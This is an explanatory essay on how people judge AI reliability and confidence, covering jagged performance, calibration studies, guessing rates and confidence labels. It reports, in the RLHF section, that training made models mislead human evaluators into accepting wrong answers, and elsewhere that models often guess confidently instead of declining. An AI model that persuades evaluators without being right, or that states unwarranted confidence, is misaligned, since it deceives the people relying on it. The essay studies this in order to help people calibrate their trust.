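The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes. If a model made a third as many mistakes, people would believe far fewer wrong answers, even if they were slightly more confident in each one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people were no better at spotting where GPT-4 would fail than where weaker models would. It does not show that GPT-4 was less accurate on the questions people would have given it. The models tested are now outdated, and respondents judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas regular users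 know which model they are using and see many answers.

The underlying point still holds for newer models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes it in economic terms, arguing that what users gain from an AI depends on both its average quality and whether they can find the areas where it is reliable.

### Uneven performance now

Researchers call AI performance "jagged" when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as matching experts on standard tests in many subjects while failing at some basic tasks.

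This is still true at the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished their work without human help:

| Work given to agents | Estimated success | Period |
|---|---|---|
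| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October 2026 |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% | August to mid-October 2026 |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (23% in March) | October 2026 |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (13% in March) | October 2026 |

The two kinds of work differ by 54 points, while shorter and longer tasks differ by only 11, so a researcher deciding what to delegate would learn more from the kind of task than from its length. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have changed what they delegated as agents improved. The estimates also lack a human comparison, so writing the serving code may be harder for people too.

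An AI's weak spots can change within months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement and credited humans with the ideas they sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. The researchers said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The same article gives an example of an easy mistake in hard work. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument. Professional mathematicians make sign errors too, so the mistake is weak evidence that the model is bad at maths, though a reader who knew nothing else about the model might have guessed that it was. The mistake is also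 little reason to doubt the proofs that a computer had checked.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI failure

If the same tasks became hard for AI models and for people, projecting human difficulty onto the models would no longer be a mistake. Recent studies differ on how close models are to this point.

The clearest evidence that tasks easy for people are not always easy for AI comes from the simple tasks that Kelly and colleagues wrote for their November 2026 study. People were least accurate on maths and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%). The 18 models showed the reverse pattern, scoring 98% on maths and algorithms and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories that people found easier. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost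 always solved. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

The researchers favoured tasks that people did better than earlier models, so the correlation may be less negative, or even positive, in ordinary work. Also, nearly all the human errors were slips by the people answering. Losing track during a long deduction is a different kind of difficulty from the kind an exam measures.

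Word puzzles give a more mixed picture. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgements were correct and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three were wrong. Human difficulty still helped to rank the puzzles, but human failure on a puzzle no longer meant that the model would fail too.

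*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the spelling-constrained puzzles that were hard for people partly overlapped with those that were hard for models. The proprietary models performed better than the others, and their results matched human difficulty more closely. But models missed some words that over 80% of people found, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people.

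*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers in schoolwork, found that language models did not reliably do better on items where human markers agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that humans disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, while models often have trouble with things like children's spelling.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes a more general reason. People can monitor their own work and change approach after several failures, which lets them recover from mistakes. A model that lacks such an ability can fail at a simple task that depends on it while excelling at a difficult one that does not. On this view, how hard a task is for people will become a better guide to how well a model does it as developers add the missing abilities.

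These studies used different tasks and models, so they cannot show whether the link has strengthened over time. They suggest that how hard people find a task is more useful for comparing tasks of the same kind than tasks of different kinds. The manager might reasonably expect a model to do worse on a complicated licensing question than on a routine one. It would be riskier to assume that a model that can answer the complicated question can also read a bar chart.

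Asking the model how hard a task is may not help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was only −0.185. They could recognise the very hardest tasks, but their ratings were not very informative about the rest.

### How much an easy mistake by an AI should count

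A manager who is unsure whether a model's mistakes follow human difficulty can allow for both possibilities. Suppose they are equally likely. In the first, the model behaves like the human assistants in the first table. In the second, it gets either 90% or 60% of all tasks right, whatever people find hard. The model then fails an easy task. This happens 11% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second, so the chance that human difficulty is irrelevant rises from 50% to

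0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11) = 69%

A mistake on an easy task is therefore evidence that the model is weak, but also that its mistakes don't follow the human pattern, which makes it weaker evidence that the model will fail at hard tasks. The manager's expected success rate on hard tasks falls only from 56% to 52%. If the manager had been certain that the model's mistakes followed human difficulty, it would have fallen from 38% to 19%. Similarly, a success on a hard task is evidence of high ability, but it also raises to 67% the chance that human difficulty is irrelevant, which makes it weaker evidence that the model can do easy tasks.

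If the tasks that are easy or hard for people become easy or hard for later models too, the larger drop in trust after an easy mistake will be justified, because the mistake will be a good reason to distrust the model's harder work. A high exam score will also be a better guide to performance on everyday tasks than it is now, and it will make sense to give a model all the work up to some level of difficulty.

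A manager whose model adds up three licence fees incorrectly can give it twenty more sums of the same kind. If it gets them all right, the first error was probably a rare slip. If it gets five wrong, the manager should check every total it produces, but would still need separate evidence to judge how well it reads a statute.

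## How people judge the confidence of a person and of a machine

When the human assistant hands over the licensing memo, the manager can ask how sure the assistant is. The answer is useful if the assistant is usually surer when right than when wrong. Suppose 80% of the assistant's memos are right, and the assistant says "I'm sure" about 75% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. The chance that a memo is right when the assistant is sure is

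(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 92%

When the assistant isn't sure, the manager's confidence in the memo should be 57%. If the assistant said "I'm sure" about every memo, the manager would learn nothing from it, and their confidence should stay at 80%.

### Why confidence is evidence between people

According to the Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white?*, most researchers in the field now agree that a witness's confidence in identifying someone is a sign of accuracy, although researchers once advised police and courts to discount it. But other people can distort that confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an officer might show a witness a lineup made up only of suspects, then tell the witness that a hesitant choice was clearly correct. By the time of the trial, the witness may be sincerely certain and wrong. A manager who responds to an assistant's tentative memo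 with "That's what I thought" could also make the assistant more confident, and might then mistake that confidence for independent support of their own opinion.

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether knowledge makes people confident and confidence makes them persuasive. Participants conferred in pairs and tried to earn money by identifying a target, but only one person in each pair had good information about it. The first experiment, which used faces, supported both hypotheses. Partners in the experiments shared interests, so neither could gain by bluffing.

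An assistant who wants to impress the manager might gain by sounding sure about everything, at least until someone discovers a mistake. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) argues that people who speak confidently commit themselves to a claim and accept a penalty if it turns out to be false, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* describes a similar argument, in which excessive self-belief carries a penalty, so only people with something to offer can sustain the boldest claims.

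### The confidence heuristic

People may simply assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. The advisers' confidence also affected students' judgments of how much each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions each had made.

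In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always predicted the same direction, and both were right in 18 of 24 cases. They differed only in their stated confidence, which was 15 percentage points higher for the overconfident adviser (80%, for example, where the other said 65%).

This makes the students' preference less foolish than it looks. Suppose one adviser gives every stock a 75% chance of rising, another gives every stock 90%, and 18 of the 24 rise. The first adviser is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better average squared error, a standard score for such forecasts (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better). But someone who compared the two one stock at a time would see the overconfident adviser come closer to the truth on all 18 stocks that rose, or three times out of four.

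Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, showed that an error hurts a confident witness's credibility more than a cautious one's. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no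 error, but less credible when there was.

Each version had only about 12 students, but a second experiment with 103 people gave a similar result. When two witnesses to a car accident contradicted each other, participants first believed the confident one over the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible.

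MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses and concluded that a witness's credibility depended on whether their confidence matched their accuracy, not on either one alone. The ability to judge this may develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults found informants less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

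It is reasonable to penalise a confident error more. Suppose the manager thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. When a careful assistant is sure, they are right 95% of the time, but a bluffer is right only 60% of the time. If the assistant is sure of something and turns out to be wrong, the chance that they are a bluffer rises to

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 89%

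The manager should then expect 64% of the assistant's confident claims to be right, down from 78%. If the assistant had called the answer a guess, the error would give the manager little reason to doubt the assistant's confident claims.

Vullioud and colleagues found the same reversal with advice. When a confident and an unconfident adviser gave identical advice, participants were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. Advisers also lost more trust when people had followed them because of their confidence than because of their competence. This suggests that listeners hold people responsible for sounding sure as well as for being wrong.

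### The listener has to learn the outcome

Sah and colleagues varied confidence and accuracy separately. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The adviser named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level, which averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the adviser's credibility:

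| Adviser's record | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

If an adviser's stated confidence were accurate and each answer were independent, five errors in a row would happen about once in 3 million tries at 95% confidence and about once in six at 30%. The errors were therefore strong evidence against the confident adviser's figures, but they were compatible with the cautious adviser's.

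The cautious adviser who was right every time was badly calibrated too, since someone with a 30% chance of being right would get five out of five only about once in 400 tries. An adviser who is better than they claim is still useful, but participants rated this one slightly lower than the confident one in the first study. The gap was not significant when the researchers repeated the test.

People rated overconfident advisers lower but did not clearly give their advice less weight. When people received feedback, they gave accurate advisers more weight than inaccurate ones (84% against 54% in the first study), but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved towards the advice.

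The second study, with 377 people, also included a group who received no feedback and a group who had to pay for it with a lottery ticket toward a $100 prize. The table shows how much weight people gave the advice:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| At a price | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

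Without feedback, people gave accurate and inaccurate advisers about the same weight and relied on how confident the adviser was. When people had to pay for feedback, they bought it an average of 0.6 times out of five if the adviser was confident and 1.6 times if the adviser was cautious. Confidence therefore also reduced the checks that might have revealed an adviser's errors.

Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment with dots showed that people can sometimes tell without feedback when an adviser's confidence is well placed, but they need fairly good judgement of their own to compare with the advice. The manager lacks that judgement on legal questions.

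### Confidence without a claim

Even when listeners learn the outcome, they may not penalise someone who only acted confident. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose a partner for a task with a possible cash prize. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds, and only voice and posture showed how confident they were. The table shows how many people chose the confident candidate before and after learning that both had scored below average:

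| How the candidate showed confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| By voice and posture | 69% | 67% |

A replication with 201 people gave similar results. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Someone who leans back and speaks firmly has not claimed to be good at anything specific, so a bad score does not prove them wrong. Nonverbal confidence did hurt the candidate's reputation when the researchers clearly tied it to a claim that could be false.

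The experiments did not involve AI, but a language model's memo can convey confidence in a similarly indirect way, through smooth, authoritative prose with no indication of how likely its conclusion is to be right. If the regulator disagrees, the manager can blame the model for a wrong answer but not for a false statement of certainty. Asking the model to give that likelihood as a percentage would at least provide an estimate to compare with later results.

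### Why a machine seems surer than a person

People also infer confidence from behaviour when nobody states it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on whether people do this differently for humans and machines. In the first three, participants practised finding a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. They then watched another agent make the same kind of choice and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent was described as another person in some blocks and as a machine in others, but its accuracy and response times were generated in the same way in both.

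The fourth and sixth experiments used choices that earlier participants had really made. The researchers randomly attributed each choice to a person or an algorithm. These are the average confidence ratings:

| Experiment | People | Task | Machine | Machine's rating | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the pattern | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Find the pattern, at machine-like speed | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
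| 3 | 56 | Find the pattern, at machine-like speed | Algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Pick the country with the larger or smaller population | Algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | Algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Participants rated the machine as more confident than the person by 9 to 12 points on the visual task and by 4 points on the population questions. The ratings did not differ significantly overall for emotions. In the first experiment, participants also rated the machine as more competent (*d* = 0.70) and more trustworthy (*d* = 0.33).

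Participants did take behaviour into account. In the first experiment, they gave correct choices an average confidence rating of 55 and wrong ones 45, and they judged faster choices to be more confident. Easier tasks raised the ratings when the agent was right but not when it was wrong, as also happens when people rate confidence in their own choices. But task difficulty affected ratings of the robot only about half as much as ratings of the person, so participants seem to have expected a machine to stay confident when the task got harder.

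Colombatto and Fleming call the gap between the confidence ratings for machines and for people an illusion of confidence. Their experiments show that labeling the performer as a person or a machine changed the ratings, but not that the lower ratings for people were more accurate. The expectation that machines are more confident may even be right for some real systems, since the paper cites image-recognition research in which models' confidence rose on harder cases. The risk for someone delegating work is treating that confidence as a sign of accuracy.

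The gap shrank but did not disappear as participants watched more choices. It was largest at the start for people who had just watched a person do the task. This suggests that they began with an expectation about machines and then adjusted it.

The emotion experiment is harder to interpret. People who saw the algorithm first gave the person higher ratings (73.2 against 68.9), while people who saw the person first gave the algorithm higher ratings (71.0 against 67.4). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make surprising choices raised participants' opinion of the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that ratings rose during the experiment, so whichever agent came second received higher ratings.

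### Belief in accuracy, and taking advice

The seventh experiment tested whether people see an agent as more confident because they believe it is more accurate. Its 57 participants watched two algorithms do the visual task and saw whether each answer was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both about 65% accurate, stopped giving feedback and asked participants to rate how confident each algorithm was. The algorithm with the better record received an average confidence rating of 58.9, compared with 55.1 for the other.

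This shows that beliefs about accuracy can change how confident an agent seems, but such beliefs probably don't explain the whole gap between machines and people. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of less than 4 points in the ratings. At that rate, the 9-point gap in the first experiment would require people to believe the robot was more than 50 points more accurate than the person, which is hardly possible on a task where guessing scores 50%. The comparison is rough, because participants may have noticed that the two algorithms had become equally good. Colombatto and Fleming think that both beliefs about accuracy and a general tendency to see AI as confident play a part.

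In the fifth experiment, 52 participants made their own choice on the visual task, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed, participants switched about 30% of the time overall. The odds of switching were about four times as high for the algorithm, although the two advisers were equally accurate. Switching rates of 43% and 16%, for example, would give that ratio.

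The experiment did not measure how confident the advisers seemed, so it cannot show that perceived confidence caused the switching. Participants may have followed the algorithm only because they thought it was more accurate. An AI label may also make people surer of themselves. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study based on the 2024 Olympics, people were slightly more confident in their own assessments when the information they received was labeled as coming from AI rather than from an expert.

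Colombatto and Fleming's agents were robots or algorithms that only picked an option, not chatbots that wrote text. The researchers registered the first experiment in December 2022 and the last in September 2024, so participants' ideas about AI may have changed since. The results are good evidence that a machine label can make identical choices seem more confident, but they do not show how confident a language model seems to people reading its memo.

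### Human cues in a language model's answer

Readers cannot see hesitation in a finished memo, whether a person or a model wrote it. A manager can question a human assistant face to face and watch for pauses, but a model's replies will usually be as fluent as its memo.

A machine's speed is still visible, but it has different causes from a person's. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment took a quick choice as a sign that the person or robot making it was confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person. A chatbot may be slow because the answer is long, the servers are busy or the user has chosen a setting that makes it reason for longer. That extra reasoning can make the answer more accurate, so a manager who takes the delay as a sign of doubt could trust the better answer less.

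Written text also has no tone of voice, but this may matter less than it seems. Sah and colleagues cite research in which written expressions of confidence influenced people most, even when they met their adviser in person. A language model can write "certainly" or "probably" as easily as a person can, but Colombatto and Fleming note that the confidence current models express sometimes does not match their accuracy.

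The largest difference is what the speaker can lose by being wrong. A human assistant who makes a confident error loses some of the manager's trust, but a model has no career or reputation to protect, so its next memo may sound just as confident after an error.

Listeners have some reason to believe a person's confident claim before they know the person's record, because the person stands to lose something by being wrong. A model has nothing to lose, so listeners need evidence that it is right more often when it sounds sure. Its confidence can still be informative, and people can test it, as they can test how often a smoke alarm goes off for no reason.

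The manager could collect that evidence by asking both the assistant and the model to mark every memo "sure" or "unsure", then comparing the marks with the regulator's decisions. If the model's "unsure" memos are right as often as its "sure" ones, the manager should ignore the model's marks, even if the assistant's are reliable.

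## When people over-trust confident answers from language models

A language model's internal confidence in an answer can be far from the confidence its words convey to the reader. Suppose the manager asks a model whether the company needs a licence and allows only "yes" or "no". The model computes a probability for each word it could write next. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, its internal confidence in "yes" is

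0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%

The memo it then writes may open with "The company requires a licence" and never mention the other 25%.

For questions without fixed options, researchers often let the model answer, ask it whether that answer is true, and measure the probability it gives to "true". Ordinary users don't see this probability. They can ask the model for a percentage, but the model generates that percentage like any other text, so it may not match the probability researchers measure.

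Internal confidence is also harder to measure in models that reason in writing before they answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that if the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", this biases the probability that the model then writes "C". That probability no longer shows how uncertain the reasoning was.

### How well models grade their own answers

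For this reason, Michael and colleagues mainly studied stated confidence. In a preregistered study, they gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked the models how likely each answer was to be right. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on LSAT logic problems, where their accuracy was 59%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

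Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which little besides difficulty varied. They gave the model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They used US life tables to find the real chance.

| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Real chance of being right |
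|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The real chance rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46 points. Any judge whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect that people also show.

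The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test than the six others. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the rest. Claude Haiku 3 barely adjusted its confidence to difficulty. The reasoning models tended to be newer or larger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Newer models have since replaced many of the 11 tested.

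*Beyond Confidence* (2026) supports the finding about hard questions. All 12 models it covers were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones, by 12 to 40 points. It gives less support to the finding about easy questions, since only one model was underconfident on the standard tasks, and only by 2.5 points. Those tasks may not have been easy enough to show the effect.

A manager could therefore discount a model's stated confidence on hard questions, but the questions that seem hard to a person may not be the ones that are hard for the model.

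Good calibration on average also doesn't guarantee that a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so the number mostly indicated which model had produced it. On the life-expectancy test, by contrast, the reasoning models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance of being right. The reliability of a model's stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the task.

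A model's confidence in an answer may also depend on whose answer it is said to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in answers presented as their own and as the user's. If the overconfidence described in the title extends from multiple-choice questions to memos, a manager might get a more sceptical review of a model's memo by giving it back to the model in a new conversation as someone else's draft.

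### Guessing instead of declining

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead, using a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, business and health. The version in the firm's current index has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The measure is

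guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". It is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. In the firm's results from autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59% across leading models:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
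| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that the model answers wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't know, so the share of all its answers that are wrong can be lower. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. A second model knows only 40 answers but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the other 60. It gives about 2 wrong answers, so 94% of its answers are right. The first model is more useful to someone who can easily check the answers, and the second to someone who can't check them at all.

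The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, and doesn't show how confident the wrong answers sounded. It can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy, but the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher again.

### What readers believe about an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini for short trivia questions. Each model answered and then wrote an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, without seeing any probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was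 right.

In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers with explanations in the models' default style. For the multiple-choice questions, people mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. The models' internal confidence was imperfect but much closer to their real accuracy. The calibration gap is this difference between people's confidence in the answers and the models' internal confidence.

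The researchers measured discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Share of answers right | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

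Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence would identify the right one about three times in four, while readers would identify it about three times in five. This difference is the discrimination gap. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations included little of it.

The calibration gap may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Someone who correctly estimated a model's accuracy on the full set of questions would have looked overconfident on this selection. The selection doesn't explain the discrimination gap, since readers and models ranked the same answers.

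### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the typical long version had 115 words and the short one 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

People sensibly trusted answers less when the wording expressed more doubt. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, with moderate evidence of no real difference). The models had written more only because the researchers hadn't asked them to be brief, though a reader could reasonably take a detailed explanation as a sign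 of knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's words matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as ratings of an "I am not sure" explanation when the model had low confidence in its answer. In this subset, both gaps narrowed substantially for all three models, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'.

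This result comes from a simulation, because nobody used a system that worked this way. A real system might do better if users learned that its warnings were informative, or worse if they grew tired of them.

The matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most knew too little to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the rejected one was right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer is useful only to someone who can get a better one. The manager could send a lawyer the memos for which the model's confidence is low, but participants had no expert to consult.

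### How training can make wrong answers convincing

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is. First, once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. Second, developers train models on people's choices between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and people tend to prefer detailed answers.

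Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the second idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People with limited time judged models' answers from before and after such training. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Afterwards, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. The models were small and are now outdated, so these figures are not estimates for current models.

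Later researchers looked for the cause in the training method. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to imitate examples tend to stay calibrated, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident because confidence increases the reward. If so, overconfidence results from what developers reward, which they can change. Michael and colleagues cite one attempt to build calibration into the reward.

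### Saying "I'm not sure"

Companies can also change how a model words its answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and attributed to an invented AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source.

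Two groups saw an expression of doubt at the start of half of the AI's answers. The researchers chose which answers would include it without regard to whether they were right. One group saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Own final answer right |
|---|---|---|
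| AI with no doubts | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person doubts | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person doubts, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubts, such as "It's not clear", had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people more often took "I'm not sure" as a sign of the system's own limits (21%, against 7% for "It's not clear"), and more often took "It's not clear" as a sign that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting.

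People without the AI did as well as any group, partly because they searched the internet themselves. They reported doing so for 93% of questions, compared with 19% in the group whose AI expressed no doubts. An AI that is wrong half the time is a poor substitute for searching, though a more accurate one might be adequate.

The expressions of doubt also had a cost. The table compares how often people were right when the AI's answer came with and without one:

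| Wording | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

First-person doubts gained about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lost 3 when it was right. If those effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, adding doubts at random would help only while

8.4 × (1 − AI's accuracy) > 3.0 × AI's accuracy

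which means an accuracy below about 74%. For the impersonal wording, the limit is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a company can't fix over-trust by making an accurate model hedge everything. The doubts have to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Frequent doubts can also put people off. Participants who saw the first-person version were less willing to use the system again.

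### Sources and inconsistencies

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Sources can help readers catch a wrong answer only if the readers look at them. In the medical experiment, participants said they had relied partly on reading the linked pages for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Contradictions within an answer are easier to notice because readers don't have to open a link to see them, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

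### Confidence labels that mislead

A company can display a confidence label beside each answer instead of changing the wording. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions rather than using a language model, and half were right. In a pilot study, people working alone were right only about 26% of the time.

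In eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence label fitted the suggestion, meaning that right suggestions were labelled high and wrong ones low. In seven, the label was misleading because wrong suggestions were labelled high and right ones low. The other five had medium labels. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after seeing suggestions with fitting labels and by 2 points after those with misleading labels.

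The larger problem in this study was under-trust. When people had first chosen a wrong answer and then received a right suggestion, they mostly accepted it if it had a high-confidence label and mostly rejected it if it had a low-confidence one. The study measured this with an index that is above 1 when staying wrong is more common than accepting the correction. It was 0.53 for high-confidence labels and 5.96 for low-confidence ones. Most people who were right at first kept their answer even when a wrong suggestion had a high-confidence label.

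Rejecting suggestions labelled as low confidence was reasonable in itself, since the label implies that the suggestion may be wrong. However, everyone saw the same mixture of labels, which were right only slightly more often than they were misleading. The experiment therefore shows how a good or bad label affects a single decision, but not how people would treat a system whose labels were consistently good, or whether they would learn to ignore labels that were consistently bad.

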